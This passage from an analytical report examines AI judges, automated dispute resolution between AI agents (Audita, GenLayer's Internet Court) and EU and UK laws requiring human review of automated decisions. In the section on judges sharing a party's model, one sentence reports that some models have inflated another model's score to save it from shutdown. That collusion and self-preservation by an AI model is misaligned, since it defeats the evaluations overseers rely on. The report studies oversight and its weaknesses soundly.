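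The court also tested the tools with 90 prepared questions, ten for each tool. The writing and translation tools scored between 9.3 and 9.8 out of 10, and the legal research tools between 7.8 and 9.0. The tool for checking and formatting legal citations produced a hallucination, meaning invented information. Ten questions are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a judge might be especially likely to trust a tool designed to correct references.

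Halfway through the trial, an update to Microsoft's platform changed how the tools behaved, and the court had to test everything again. A court that relies on a commercial model would have to repeat its tests after every such change, or find a supplier that lets it stay on one version.

### Why Vos requires consent and legislation

Geoffrey Vos gave two lectures on AI and judging in 2026, while he was head of civil justice in England and Wales. In the April lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) predicted that "basic economics" would lead courts to use machines to inform or direct routine decisions. He thinks specialised programs will decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges. One early use might be calculating compensation for injuries, which a group of French legal experts has also recommended. He expects that courts will need both sides' agreement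 at first, and that people will give it automatically once they see how much time and money they save.

Vos still holds that judicial decisions differ from other official decisions. A government may use AI to set someone's pension, but the pensioner can challenge the amount in court, and cannot challenge it again after the court's final decision. If a machine also decided the court case, it could be the last to review another machine's mistake. Vos would therefore allow machine-made judgments only with the parties' fully informed consent, and only after a careful public debate followed by legislation.

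In August, Vos (2026) added a legal reason in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Vos thinks an AI can probably never be such a tribunal, though he notes that some people disagree.

Of the three requirements, independence looks the hardest for a machine to meet. Parliament could establish an AI tribunal by law, and researchers could test its impartiality by changing details that should not matter, much as Klerman and Spamann changed the parties' occupations. But a company that can alter the model overnight has power over the tribunal that nobody should have over a judge, even if it never intends to use it. A court could reduce this risk by running a fixed model on its own computers, but someone would still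 have to choose the model and its instructions.

Consent solves the problem only if people have a real choice. Vos imagines litigants who prefer a decision in minutes, at little or no cost, to waiting months or years for a judge. Someone who needs the money for rent may accept an automated decision because they can't wait, even if they don't trust it. Vos also points out that eBay settles 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them reportedly without human involvement. This shows that people will accept automated decisions about purchases, but a disappointed buyer can still go to court, while a litigant who gave up a human judge for good would have no human judge to turn to.

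### A judge with 1,000 recommendations

Vos finds it hardest to draw the line between decisions a machine makes and decisions it assists with. Legal research tools can already answer the question the judge has to decide, as well as find the relevant cases. They answer far faster than a person can check, and judges will probably check less as they come to trust the tools. Vos argues that if a judge receives 1,000 decisions from a machine, pressure of time and money will "inevitably" lead the judge to approve them.

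The arithmetic supports him. At half an hour each, 1,000 cases would take 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks. A judge who had to finish in one 40-hour week would have 2.4 minutes for each case. Software users approve nearly every command a coding agent proposes. A judge has more training and a stronger sense of duty, but these would not give the judge more time for each case.

"Inevitably" is still too strong, because a court could limit how many recommendations each judge receives. But a court that buys such a system to clear a backlog has little reason to do that. It also matters how the tool saves time. Translating a document in a minute frees an hour that the judge can spend on the case, whereas recommending an outcome saves time mostly because the judge thinks less about the outcome.

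Rules about which tasks AI may do are therefore more useful than a general promise that a human will decide. Québec's trial of AI tools excluded drafting and legal interpretation. The Los Angeles contract lets the tool draft the ruling, so the judge may start from the tool's analysis of the case. A court that wants AI recommendations could also ask judges to record a provisional view before seeing one, but this would lose much of the time saved.

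Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, raised the same problem in May in *AI and Civil Justice* (Briggs, 2026). He asked whether the public would be getting the human judge it expects if an AI system reached a decision and drafted the judgment, and the judge only approved its plan and reviewed the draft. He also asked how judges would keep their skills if they mainly reviewed work that a machine had begun. Losing those skills would weaken the check over time, since a reviewer needs them to notice a bad draft.

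Briggs wants complete transparency about how far AI assists or replaces judges, but practice varies. A British tax judge disclosed in a 2025 decision that he had used AI to help produce it. Brazil lets judges choose whether to tell the parties that they used AI, but requires the courts' internal systems to record the use automatically. That record could help an investigator later, but a losing party who does not know it exists is unlikely to ask for it.

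A litigant who suspects that a judge delegated a whole ruling to AI may also be unable to sue the judge. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man claimed that a Nevada state judge had handed a ruling over to AI so completely that it was no longer the act of a judge. In August 2026, a US federal court held that she was immune because deciding a pending case is a judicial act, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*. The court did not decide whether she had used AI. There are good reasons to protect judges from angry litigants, but immunity means that a judge's "personal responsibility" for an AI draft does not include paying for the harm it causes. The litigant has to rely on an appeal or a complaint about the judge's conduct.

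### Who should draw the line

Briggs thinks whether machines should replace judges is a "democratic question" for the public to answer, because the public uses and pays for the courts. He guesses that most taxpayers would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle, but would want a human when their liberty, home or children were at stake. He expects the line between these cases to move over time.

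This is close to Vos's position on small claims, but the two tests can lead to different results. A majority could vote for machine judges in all small claims, including those of people who object. Vos's test requires each party's consent, so it would protect those people, but it would also let a debtor who gains from delay block a quick decision.

Andrew Bell, the chief justice of New South Wales, is warier of the technology itself and calls his approach "relatively conservative". Vos lists Bell's concerns, including poor training data, hidden bias, breaches of confidentiality, invented information and users who do not understand how the system works. Bell also worries that AI models answer confidently but then change their answer when challenged, and that they flatter their users. A judge who already leans one way may ask a chatbot for a second opinion and mostly hear agreement, which is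 a different danger from approving 1,000 recommendations.

Vos replies that people are biased too, that the technology is improving quickly, and that invented cases are the fault of lawyers who fail to check. He says it would be illogical to hold AI to a different standard from humans. His reply is fair when applied to individual lawyers. But his main safeguard is that a person must check everything an AI tool produces, and his own argument about the 1,000 recommendations implies that people under pressure will stop checking.

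### The case for an AI judge

The best argument for AI judging is that many people cannot get a human judge now, so without a machine's decision they would often get no decision. Vos estimates that 15 million people in England and Wales have a civil dispute each year. In a 2016 review of the civil courts, Briggs found that people with small and moderate claims had very poor access to justice, because lawyers cost too much and the loser may have to pay the other side's costs.

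AI may make the shortage worse. A person with a grievance can now get basic legal advice and a passable claim from a chatbot for little or nothing, and Briggs expects a "tsunami" of such claims. Judges and court staff take far longer to read a claim than a chatbot takes to write it. Briggs doubts that taxpayers will fund many more judges and staff, so he thinks courts will inevitably use AI to keep up. Brazil already has a backlog of about 80 million cases, and its judges each issue an average of nine decisions per working day, which leaves them less than an hour per decision.

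Consistency is a second argument for AI judges. Federal judges who read the same South Dakota version of the car crash case chose different states' laws, so the injured woman's compensation depended partly on which judge she got. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) tested models on criminal sentencing and found that every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. This would help a defendant who would otherwise have drawn an unusually harsh judge. However, the measure favours anything that gives typical answers. If judges as a group are too harsh towards some defendants, a model can match their average and be just as unfair.

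Shlomo Klapper, who founded Learned Hand, argues that a court can test a machine for bias more easily than it can test a person. He is right that testers can run a model on thousands of test cases without fatigue affecting its decisions and without revealing the purpose of the cases. The advantage remains only potential until courts or companies run such tests and publish the results.

These arguments are strongest for small claims about money, where delay can cost more than the claim is worth and an appeal can still correct a mistake. They are much weaker for prison or child custody, where even a short-lived error can do lasting harm. Vos asks whether the law should keep a final appeal to a human judge in every case. For small claims, such a right need not eliminate the time saved by using AI. In an invented example, if a judge needed an hour for each of 1,000 claims and 150 losing parties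 appealed the machine's decision, the judge would spend 150 hours instead of 1,000. The arrangement would work only if the appeal were cheap, losing parties knew about it, and the judge heard the case afresh instead of starting from the machine's reasons.

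## Disputes about what an AI agent did, decided by another AI

Vos expects people to accept machine decisions first in small disputes, because such decisions are cheap. Some of these disputes will be about what an AI agent did, since companies now offer agents that buy and sell for their users.

Suppose a café owner tells her buying agent to order 5,000 twelve-ounce paper cups for at most $600. A week later 5,000 sixteen-ounce cups arrive, costing $500, and the café's lids do not fit them. The café's log records an order for twelve-ounce cups. The supplier's log shows that those were out of stock, that its sales agent offered the larger cups instead, and that the buying agent accepted. An AI system must decide who bears the loss.

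eBay, which reportedly settles most disputes over its users' purchases without human involvement, decides them within 24 hours, according to Vos. But eBay hosts the listing and the order, so it doesn't have to rely on either side's copy. The café and the supplier each keep their own log, and either could have changed it.

### Which log is right

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a record that neither side can alter unnoticed. Each agent signs its messages with a secret digital key, cites the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect the message should have. A separate recorder groups the messages into batches and publishes a code computed from each batch. If anyone later edits a message, its batch no longer matches the published code.

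If the supplier had invented the acceptance, the message would lack the buying agent's signature. If the café had deleted a real acceptance, the supplier's shipping order would still cite it, and Audita would report it as missing and name its author. These protections fail if someone steals a key, and they don't cover anything the agents arrange outside the recorded channel.

A transaction record also cannot show what was delivered. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a proposed procedure for disputes between agents, stresses that valid cryptographic proof of a transaction does not establish that anyone fulfilled the contract.

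### What the owner agreed to

Even a genuine acceptance does not prove that the owner wanted larger cups. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of a person who asks an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000, and who has approved a budget but not every choice the agent makes. The protocol it describes records the terms an agent accepts and holds riskier purchases until a person approves them.

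Visa's network checks each agent's purchase against rules the user has set, such as a spending limit, according to Visa's *Security and Trust*. The sixteen-ounce cups would have passed a $600 limit. A rule against substitutes would have blocked the purchase, but the owner would have had to think of it beforehand.

*Chargebacks in agentic commerce* notes that in most early shopping systems the user still confirms the final purchase. If the owner had confirmed an order that clearly listed sixteen-ounce cups, the café's case would be much weaker. But she might confirm orders out of habit, as users of coding agents did when approving commands.

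### Tracing the mistake through four agents

Suppose the supplier's log is right, and two more agents took part. The café's checking agent should have compared the order with the owner's instruction but did nothing, and the supplier's warehouse agent shipped what the sales agent told it to. Audita would handle the case in five steps:

1. The operator defines the harm, here the delivery of the wrong cups.
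2. Audita follows the citations back from the delivery to find the messages that led to it.
3. It drops any command whose effect never reached the outcome, such as a recommendation of larger cups that arrived after the shipment had left.
4. It reruns the events with a message changed, or with a missing message added, to see whether the harm still happens.
5. It checks whether each agent broke a duty that was on a register before the incident.

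The fourth step gives each agent a degree of responsibility:

degree = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here X is a smallest set of messages whose change would have prevented the harm, W is the set of other messages that the test must hold fixed, and |X| and |W| are their sizes. If the buying agent had refused the offer, the wrong cups would not have come, so X has one member, W has none, and the degree is 1. If two café agents had each sent an acceptance and either one was enough on its own, both would have to change, and each agent's degree would be 1/2. Under a simpler test that removes one message at a time, neither agent would count as responsible.

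| Agent | Degree | Broke a duty? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's sales agent | 1 | No, it stated the new size | Involved, not culpable |
| Café's buying agent | 1 | Yes, it had to ask about substitutes | Culpable |
| Café's checking agent | 1 | Yes, it had to stop a mismatch | Culpable |
| Supplier's warehouse agent | 1 | No, it followed the order | Involved, not culpable |

The degrees are not shares of the bill, so they need not add up to 1. The duties matter more to the result. If the register had required the sales agent to get a person's consent before any substitution, the sales agent would be culpable too. When Du and Chen changed only the duties and kept the causes the same, findings of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. A large supplier that writes the duties into its standard terms could therefore settle many disputes in its own favor before they arise.

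Du and Chen intend Audita's findings as evidence for insurers, regulators and courts, not as a decision about who pays. A separate rule for who pays is needed most when nobody broke a duty. If the offer was ambiguous and the buying agent misread it honestly, there may be no culpable agent, but someone has still lost $500. Du and Chen prove that where honest mistakes are possible, no standard based only on an agent's recorded conduct can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every agent whose wrong output caused harm.

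### How Audita performed

Du and Chen built artificial incidents modeled on the structure of 42 real robot accidents, and Audita assigned responsibility correctly in every artificial incident. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita blamed no one, while LLM judges named a culprit in every run, even though their instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. When the researchers forged entries in an unsigned copy of the records, an innocent agent was blamed in all 450 attempts, but the same forgeries had no effect on the signed record.

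In another test, teams of agents worked on school mathematics problems, some with planted faults. Audita's error in assigning responsibility was 0.159 (0 is perfect), compared with 0.589 for an LLM judge. In 138 of 145 failures, the agent that made the mistake shared responsibility with the agent that should have caught it when combining the answers.

This comparison favours Audita because the correct answers followed Du and Chen's own definition of responsibility and the LLM judge could name only one culprit. On an outside benchmark of 184 logs, which nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for LLM judges. The judges ran on Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, so newer models may do better. All the incidents in Audita's own tests were simulated.

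Rerunning events would also be difficult in the café's case. The supplier would have to let an auditor operate its sales agent. If that agent used a commercial model whose answers vary from run to run, the auditor would get a statistical estimate instead of an exact result.

### A panel of AI jurors

GenLayer, a blockchain network, has language models decide disputes directly. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain, and the computers that approve entries are its validators. GenLayer's validators run various AI models and reach a verdict as follows:

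1. One validator proposes a result.
2. The others evaluate the case independently and submit encrypted votes, so they cannot copy one another.
3. If a majority agrees, the network accepts the result provisionally.
4. Anyone may appeal within a set period by depositing a bond. More validators join, and their number doubles in each further round until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part.
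5. When the period ends without an appeal, or the last appeal is over, the result becomes permanent.

GenLayer bases this on Condorcet's jury theorem, which requires voters' errors to be independent. At the correlation Kohli found among nine models, doubling a panel from 10 to 20 would add only about a tenth of an independent vote. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, the original validators also vote again alongside the new ones. Appellants earn a reward if they turn out to be correct and may lose their bond if not, but "correct" can only mean that the larger panel agreed with them.

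The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) reports that GenLayer's foundation and 26 companies launched Internet Court, an open standard for disputes between agents, on 10 July 2026. *internetcourt* (2026), Internet Court's March instructions for agents, describes a version that ran on a test network with mock money. The two sides agree on a statement to test, such as "The delivered cups hold twelve ounces", and the payment goes into escrow, where neither can spend it. If they later disagree about the outcome, each submits evidence once, and a GenLayer panel decides for one side or returns "undetermined".

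In that version the evidence had to be plain text, without files or links, so the café could not have submitted a photograph of a cup. The panel would have read the two parties' written accounts, and the supplier could have written its account to sway the models. Anthropic hides a coding agent's explanations from its reviewer to avoid this danger.

If the verdict was undetermined, the money went to whichever side had created the agreement. If the café had created the agreement and paid into escrow, it would get a refund whenever the evidence was unclear, and the supplier would bear the loss. The panel could not split the money or make a refund depend on the return of the cups.

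Coin360 notes that Internet Court's legal standing is unresolved and that nobody has identified a jurisdiction for it. It is therefore uncertain whether a court would enforce its verdicts as arbitral awards.

### What payment companies and others offer

Card networks have moved faster on payments than on disputes. In July 2026 Visa announced that agents had made live purchases from four European merchants, according to TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*. A customer can contest a card payment through a chargeback, in which the customer's bank takes the money back from the merchant. TinyFish argues that chargebacks only settle whether the cardholder authorised the payment, so they don't suit cases where an agent stays within its limit but books the wrong flight. This is somewhat oversimplified, because customers can also dispute goods that differ from their description.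 The café could dispute the cups on that ground, but the supplier would reply that they matched the order in its log.

The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network. This could compensate the café without anyone tracing the cause, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a mistake.

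Other proposals set the remedy in advance. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026) would make liability a term that both sides sign and pass it down to any agents they subcontract. Circle, a digital currency company, plans to combine AI jurors with human arbitrators, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes*.

| Scheme | Role in a dispute | Status |
|---|---|---|
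| Visa | Checks purchases against the user's limits | Agent purchases live in Europe since July 2026 |
| American Express | Covers mistakes by registered agents | Commitment announced in early 2026 |
| Internet Court | AI panel awards money in escrow | Launched July 2026, March version used mock money |
| Circle's project | AI jurors and human arbitrators | Not described as live in October 2026 |
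| PACT and ADRP | Liability terms and a dispute procedure | Drafts by individuals |
| Audita | Traces causes and breaches of duty | Research software tested in simulations |

The American Arbitration Association argued in a 2026 paper that existing contract and agency law is poorly suited to autonomous agents, according to Forkast's *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce*. The association sells dispute resolution, so it would benefit from new arrangements. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) reports that in the United States a 40-member industry body governs the standard that agents use to spend money, and that the federal government had issued no rules of its own by August.

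Under US law, an AI agent cannot itself be held legally responsible, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). Whoever decides the case, a verdict against the buying agent therefore has to name a person or company to pay, such as the café or the agent's developer. In England, a task force chaired by Vos concluded in July 2026 that businesses are likely to be liable when a chatbot they use harms consumers by giving false information.

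### When the judge runs on a party's model

Suppose the café's buying agent and the AI judge use the same model. The judge might favour the agent, since some models have inflated another model's score to save it from shutdown. A shared misreading may be more common. If the offer was ambiguous and the model tends to read it as an offer of twelve-ounce cups, the buying agent would accept it, the judge would find the acceptance reasonable, and the supplier would lose because both had made the same mistake.

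This problem is worse if the judge has to decide what a reasonable agent would have done. A language model might judge by what it would have done itself, and so excuse almost any mistake by an agent built on the same model.

The model's developer may also have money at stake. A company that sells buying agents loses customers, and perhaps has to pay compensation, when a judge finds its agents at fault. Using a different model from the same company as the judge would not remove this interest.

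An administrator could ask each side which models and companies its agents depend on, and exclude those from the panel. The administrator should not share the answers with the judges, because labels naming a model or company can shift their verdicts. GenLayer's mix of models helps, but a mixed panel can still include a party's own model. Exclusion also has limits, because few companies make the strongest models, and models from different companies share many errors.

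### Can only an AI follow the evidence?

Suppose the buying agent had bargained with 40 suppliers and exchanged 3,000 messages. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than eight hours, which makes little sense in a dispute over $500. If every message has to be read, only an AI system can do it at a reasonable cost.

But the café's case depends on only a few messages: the owner's instruction, the offer, the acceptance and the shipping order. If the messages are signed and cite one another, ordinary software can find them and check the signatures. The argument for AI is stronger when agents negotiate in long conversations without citing earlier messages, or when the evidence is a pattern across thousands of orders, such as a sales agent that switches sizes whenever stock runs low.

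AI systems can also lose track of such evidence. On the outside benchmark that Du and Chen used, the best LLM judge found the exact step that went wrong in only 34% of the logs. The time Audita's own calculation takes doubles with each additional possible cause, and it can handle about eight causes within one second, so it also depends on narrowing the evidence first.

A human reviewer hearing an appeal could read the decisive messages, ask the owner what she meant, and measure a cup. The reviewer could also judge whether the duties were fair to a small café and order a remedy that was unavailable to the AI panel, such as a refund once the cups are returned. The reviewer could not easily check thousands of messages for one the AI overlooked, so each side should be able to add messages to the selection the reviewer sees.

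GenLayer's appeals go only to more AI validators, and nobody can reverse the final result on the network. A court might still order the supplier to repay the café, but the owner would first have to find out who the supplier is and which country's courts can hear the claim.

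## Laws that require a person to decide or to review

A party that loses before GenLayer's AI panel can appeal only to more AI validators. A European company that offered its customers only this kind of appeal could break the law. Three EU laws limit what an AI reviewer may do without a person, and the United Kingdom now has a looser rule. These rules matter mostly outside the courts, and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights sets the standard within them.

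| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers it | What the person must be able to do | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | A fully automated decision with serious effects | Hear the affected person and change the decision | Applies |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Online platforms, except small firms | A complaint about a removed post or closed account, for example | Supervise the decision on the complaint | Applies |
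| AI Act, Article 14 | Companies that market high-risk AI systems | Putting such a system on the EU market | Understand, override and stop the system | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene when the affected person asks | Applies |

### When a score is the decision

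The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a loan refusal can. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions: the person expressly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law authorises it.

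Under the consent and contract exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, state their case and contest the decision. An AI system may therefore decide, subject to a human appeal, but may not be the final reviewer. If a law authorises the automated decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not require them to include a human appeal.

An organisation could try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve every one. In guidance from 2018, European data protection authorities said that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had examined the cases, but it did not persuade the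 court that their role was much more than symbolic.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), closed another way around the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court called OQ, and SCHUFA would not tell her how it had weighted her data. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that any harm came from the independent decisions of the companies that used its scores. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

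Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation of the decision, because it had not made that decision, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

The same reasoning could apply to AI reviewers. If a supplier's system recommends rejecting an appeal and a platform almost always follows its recommendations, the recommendation may legally be the decision, even though an employee signs it. But the judges set no percentage for how often a score must be followed. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal, but frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of heavy reliance. Checking what bankers do when the score is wrong would be more informative.

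### A change that is still under negotiation

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposed change to Article 22 would make the contract exception easier to use, because a company could automate a decision even if a person could have made it instead.

*The Digital Omnibus*, an article by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early draft from the member states dropped the plan to weaken Article 22. However, a May draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, still discussed the contract question in its explanatory text.

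The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament should settle its own in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Negotiations between the two can start only then (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Until the EU adopts an amendment, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling stand.

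### A person behind the complaint

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain, free of charge, when a platform removes their post or closes their account. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Under Article 20(6), suitably qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not decide it "solely on the basis of automated means".

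This rule is stricter than Article 22 in that it has no exceptions for consent or contracts and covers a single deleted comment as well as the loss of a business. But the Act does not define supervision, which could mean that an employee reads every complaint or that a manager checks a sample of a model's verdicts. The words "not solely" suggest that a person must contribute to each decision, but do not specify how much.

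A person reviewing an appeal also needs new information to consider. In October 2025 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Meta's appeals process did not appear to let users explain their position or submit evidence.

A user who loses can take the case to an outside dispute body under Article 21. National regulators certify these bodies, which normally have 90 days to decide. They charge users little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if the user wins. A user who loses the dispute does not have to cover the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. The body cannot impose its decision on the platform, but the user may still go to court.

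Certified bodies must be independent and have relevant expertise, but Article 21 has no equivalent of Article 20(6). A dispute body could therefore rely on AI more heavily than the platform whose decisions it reviews, unless the GDPR prevents it.

### An overseer who can overrule the machine

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the design of high-risk AI systems. It binds the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. The list of high-risk uses includes assessing creditworthiness, screening job applicants, and helping courts or dispute-resolution bodies apply the law to facts. An AI arbitrator offered in the EU would probably count as high-risk. Content moderation and approving coding agents' commands are not on the list.

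The provider must build the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26 of the Act, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

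Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision, and it gives a rejected applicant no appeal. Its provision on automation bias is also modest, because an overseer who has 96 seconds for each case does not get more time by knowing about the tendency.

The Act goes further for systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Two people are a better check than one, but they may make the same mistake if both start from the machine's answer. Ghanem argues, in the context of software security, that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check.

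None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for the listed uses in August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late, and so was the setting up of the national bodies that would check compliance.

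The amendment leaves the wording of Article 14 unchanged but affects its reach in other ways:

- A system already on the market when the duties begin will escape them unless its design later changes significantly. A lender could therefore keep using an old AI reviewer, and it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change.
- High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design never changes.
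- The Commission may limit Article 14 for some products if other EU safety law protects people at least as well.
- Employers must now only "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Until the duties in Article 26 begin, this is the AI Act's main training requirement for the people who check AI decisions.

### The United Kingdom's looser rule

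The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* explains. The new articles took effect in February 2026.

The EU rule forbids significant automated decisions unless an exception applies, while the UK rule permits most of them if the organisation offers safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions now apply mainly to sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin. To automate a loan decision, a British lender that uses only ordinary financial data no longer needs the applicant's consent, a contract that makes automation necessary or a law that specifically authorises it.

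The UK Act is clearer than the GDPR about token reviewers. It defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a decision still counts as solely automated if an employee approves everything without reading it. However, a government minister can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful, and could use them to loosen the test.

The practical difference between EU and UK law may be small for loans, since a lender in the EU can often rely on the contract exception. In both places, the applicant then has to ask for a human review. Suppose a machine wrongly refuses 100 applicants and 10 of them ask. Even if the reviewer corrects all 10 mistakes, the other 90 applicants still have no loan. A restriction on the original decision also protects people who would never have complained, and the UK gave up much of that protection.

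### Green's objection to human oversight

All these laws rest on the assumption that a person can catch the machine's mistakes. Ben Green, then a researcher at the University of Michigan, challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be meaningful.

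He first reviews experiments in which people show automation bias, but also override good advice and introduce biases of their own. Explanations of the algorithm's output do not reliably help, and can make people trust the algorithm more when it is wrong. He then argues that a requirement people cannot meet does more harm than no requirement. Such a requirement lets a government adopt a dubious algorithm by promising that an official will check it, and lets the government and its supplier blame the official when something goes wrong.

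The second step of Green's argument is more original and depends on politics as well as psychology. A weak check does little damage if the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, but it does damage when a legislature or the public accepts the system because a check was promised. Green cannot show how often that happens, but the EU rules create the incentive he describes, because adding a person can take a decision outside Article 22.

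Agencies could address known causes of poor oversight by giving reviewers more time, fewer cases, evidence that the machine did not select, and the authority to disagree without penalty. They could also ask reviewers to record their own view before seeing the machine's output. These changes cost money, and an agency that bought an algorithm to save staff time may be unwilling to spend it. The changes also need testing, because a reviewer with an hour per case may still defer to the machine.

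Green's evidence is also a weaker argument against appeals than against routine approval. An official who approves hundreds of recommendations rarely gets information that the system did not have. A rejected applicant who appeals can provide some, for example by explaining that the debt on her record belongs to someone else. The official still has to listen, but now has a specific reason to doubt the result.

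Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. This would catch ineffective oversight before it harmed anyone, but it would be slow, and a small agency might be unable to pay for the research.

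US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that each agency keep a file on every AI system it uses, covering the system's purpose, test results, monitoring and versions. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. If an update to the model amounted to changing the rule it applies, the agency would have to go through a new legal process.

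An agency can use one audit to support thousands of decisions, so Caputo expects the cost of oversight to grow more slowly than the number of decisions. That is an advantage over checking each decision, but a court that defers to an audit may be less willing to hear someone whose case the system got wrong.

### Who answers for a wrong refusal

Suppose a lender in the EU buys an AI reviewer from a supplier that built it on a developer's general-purpose model. The reviewer confuses two people with the same name and recommends refusing a loan. An employee approves the refusal.

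The lender is responsible to the applicant under the GDPR because it decides why and how to use her data, which makes it the "controller". If it breaches the GDPR, a regulator can fine it and the applicant can claim compensation. The employee's approval does not relieve the lender of this duty, because the employee acts for the lender and the approval is one way of carrying out the duty. The lender also cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

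The supplier may promise in its contract to cover the lender's losses. That changes which company finally pays, but the applicant never signed the contract and can still claim against the lender. The supplier's duties depend on what it does with the applicant's data. If it only runs software on the lender's instructions, it has narrower duties under the GDPR. If it calculates its own score and lenders rely heavily on that score, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the supplier has made a decision too. From December 2027, it may also have to comply with Article 14 of the AI Act as the provider of a high-risk system.

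The developer of the underlying model is less directly involved in the decision. The July amendment to the AI Act requires companies that supply models or tools for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access they will give the system's provider. This should help the provider find out why the reviewer confused two names. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also disclose known failures, unless it had clearly ruled out such use.

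The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives people another way to claim against software makers for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury and damage to property or private data, so it would not compensate someone whose only loss was missing out on a loan.

Under these laws, the employee usually has no direct duty to the applicant, although the lender might discipline the employee. Discipline could be fair if the employee ignored an obvious mismatch in the dates of birth. If the lender had made a proper check impossible, the employee would be a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. Ghanem would reserve accountability for people, along with deciding what a system is supposed to do and stopping it as a last resort.

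The law on how these parties should share a loss is still largely unsettled. The European Commission proposed a separate law on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so many claims depend on national rules about fault. An applicant may struggle to prove which company caused the error when the evidence is in the supplier's logs. It is also unclear how far the SCHUFA ruling applies to a supplier whose system reviews decisions for one client rather than selling scores to many.

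### Robodebt, a scheme whose failures investigators traced

Australia has already had a long investigation of this kind, into a welfare debt scheme known as Robodebt. The scheme began in 2015, was automated in 2016 and used simple arithmetic, not modern AI. To find overpayments, the welfare agency compared the income that recipients had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, the system divided the annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt.

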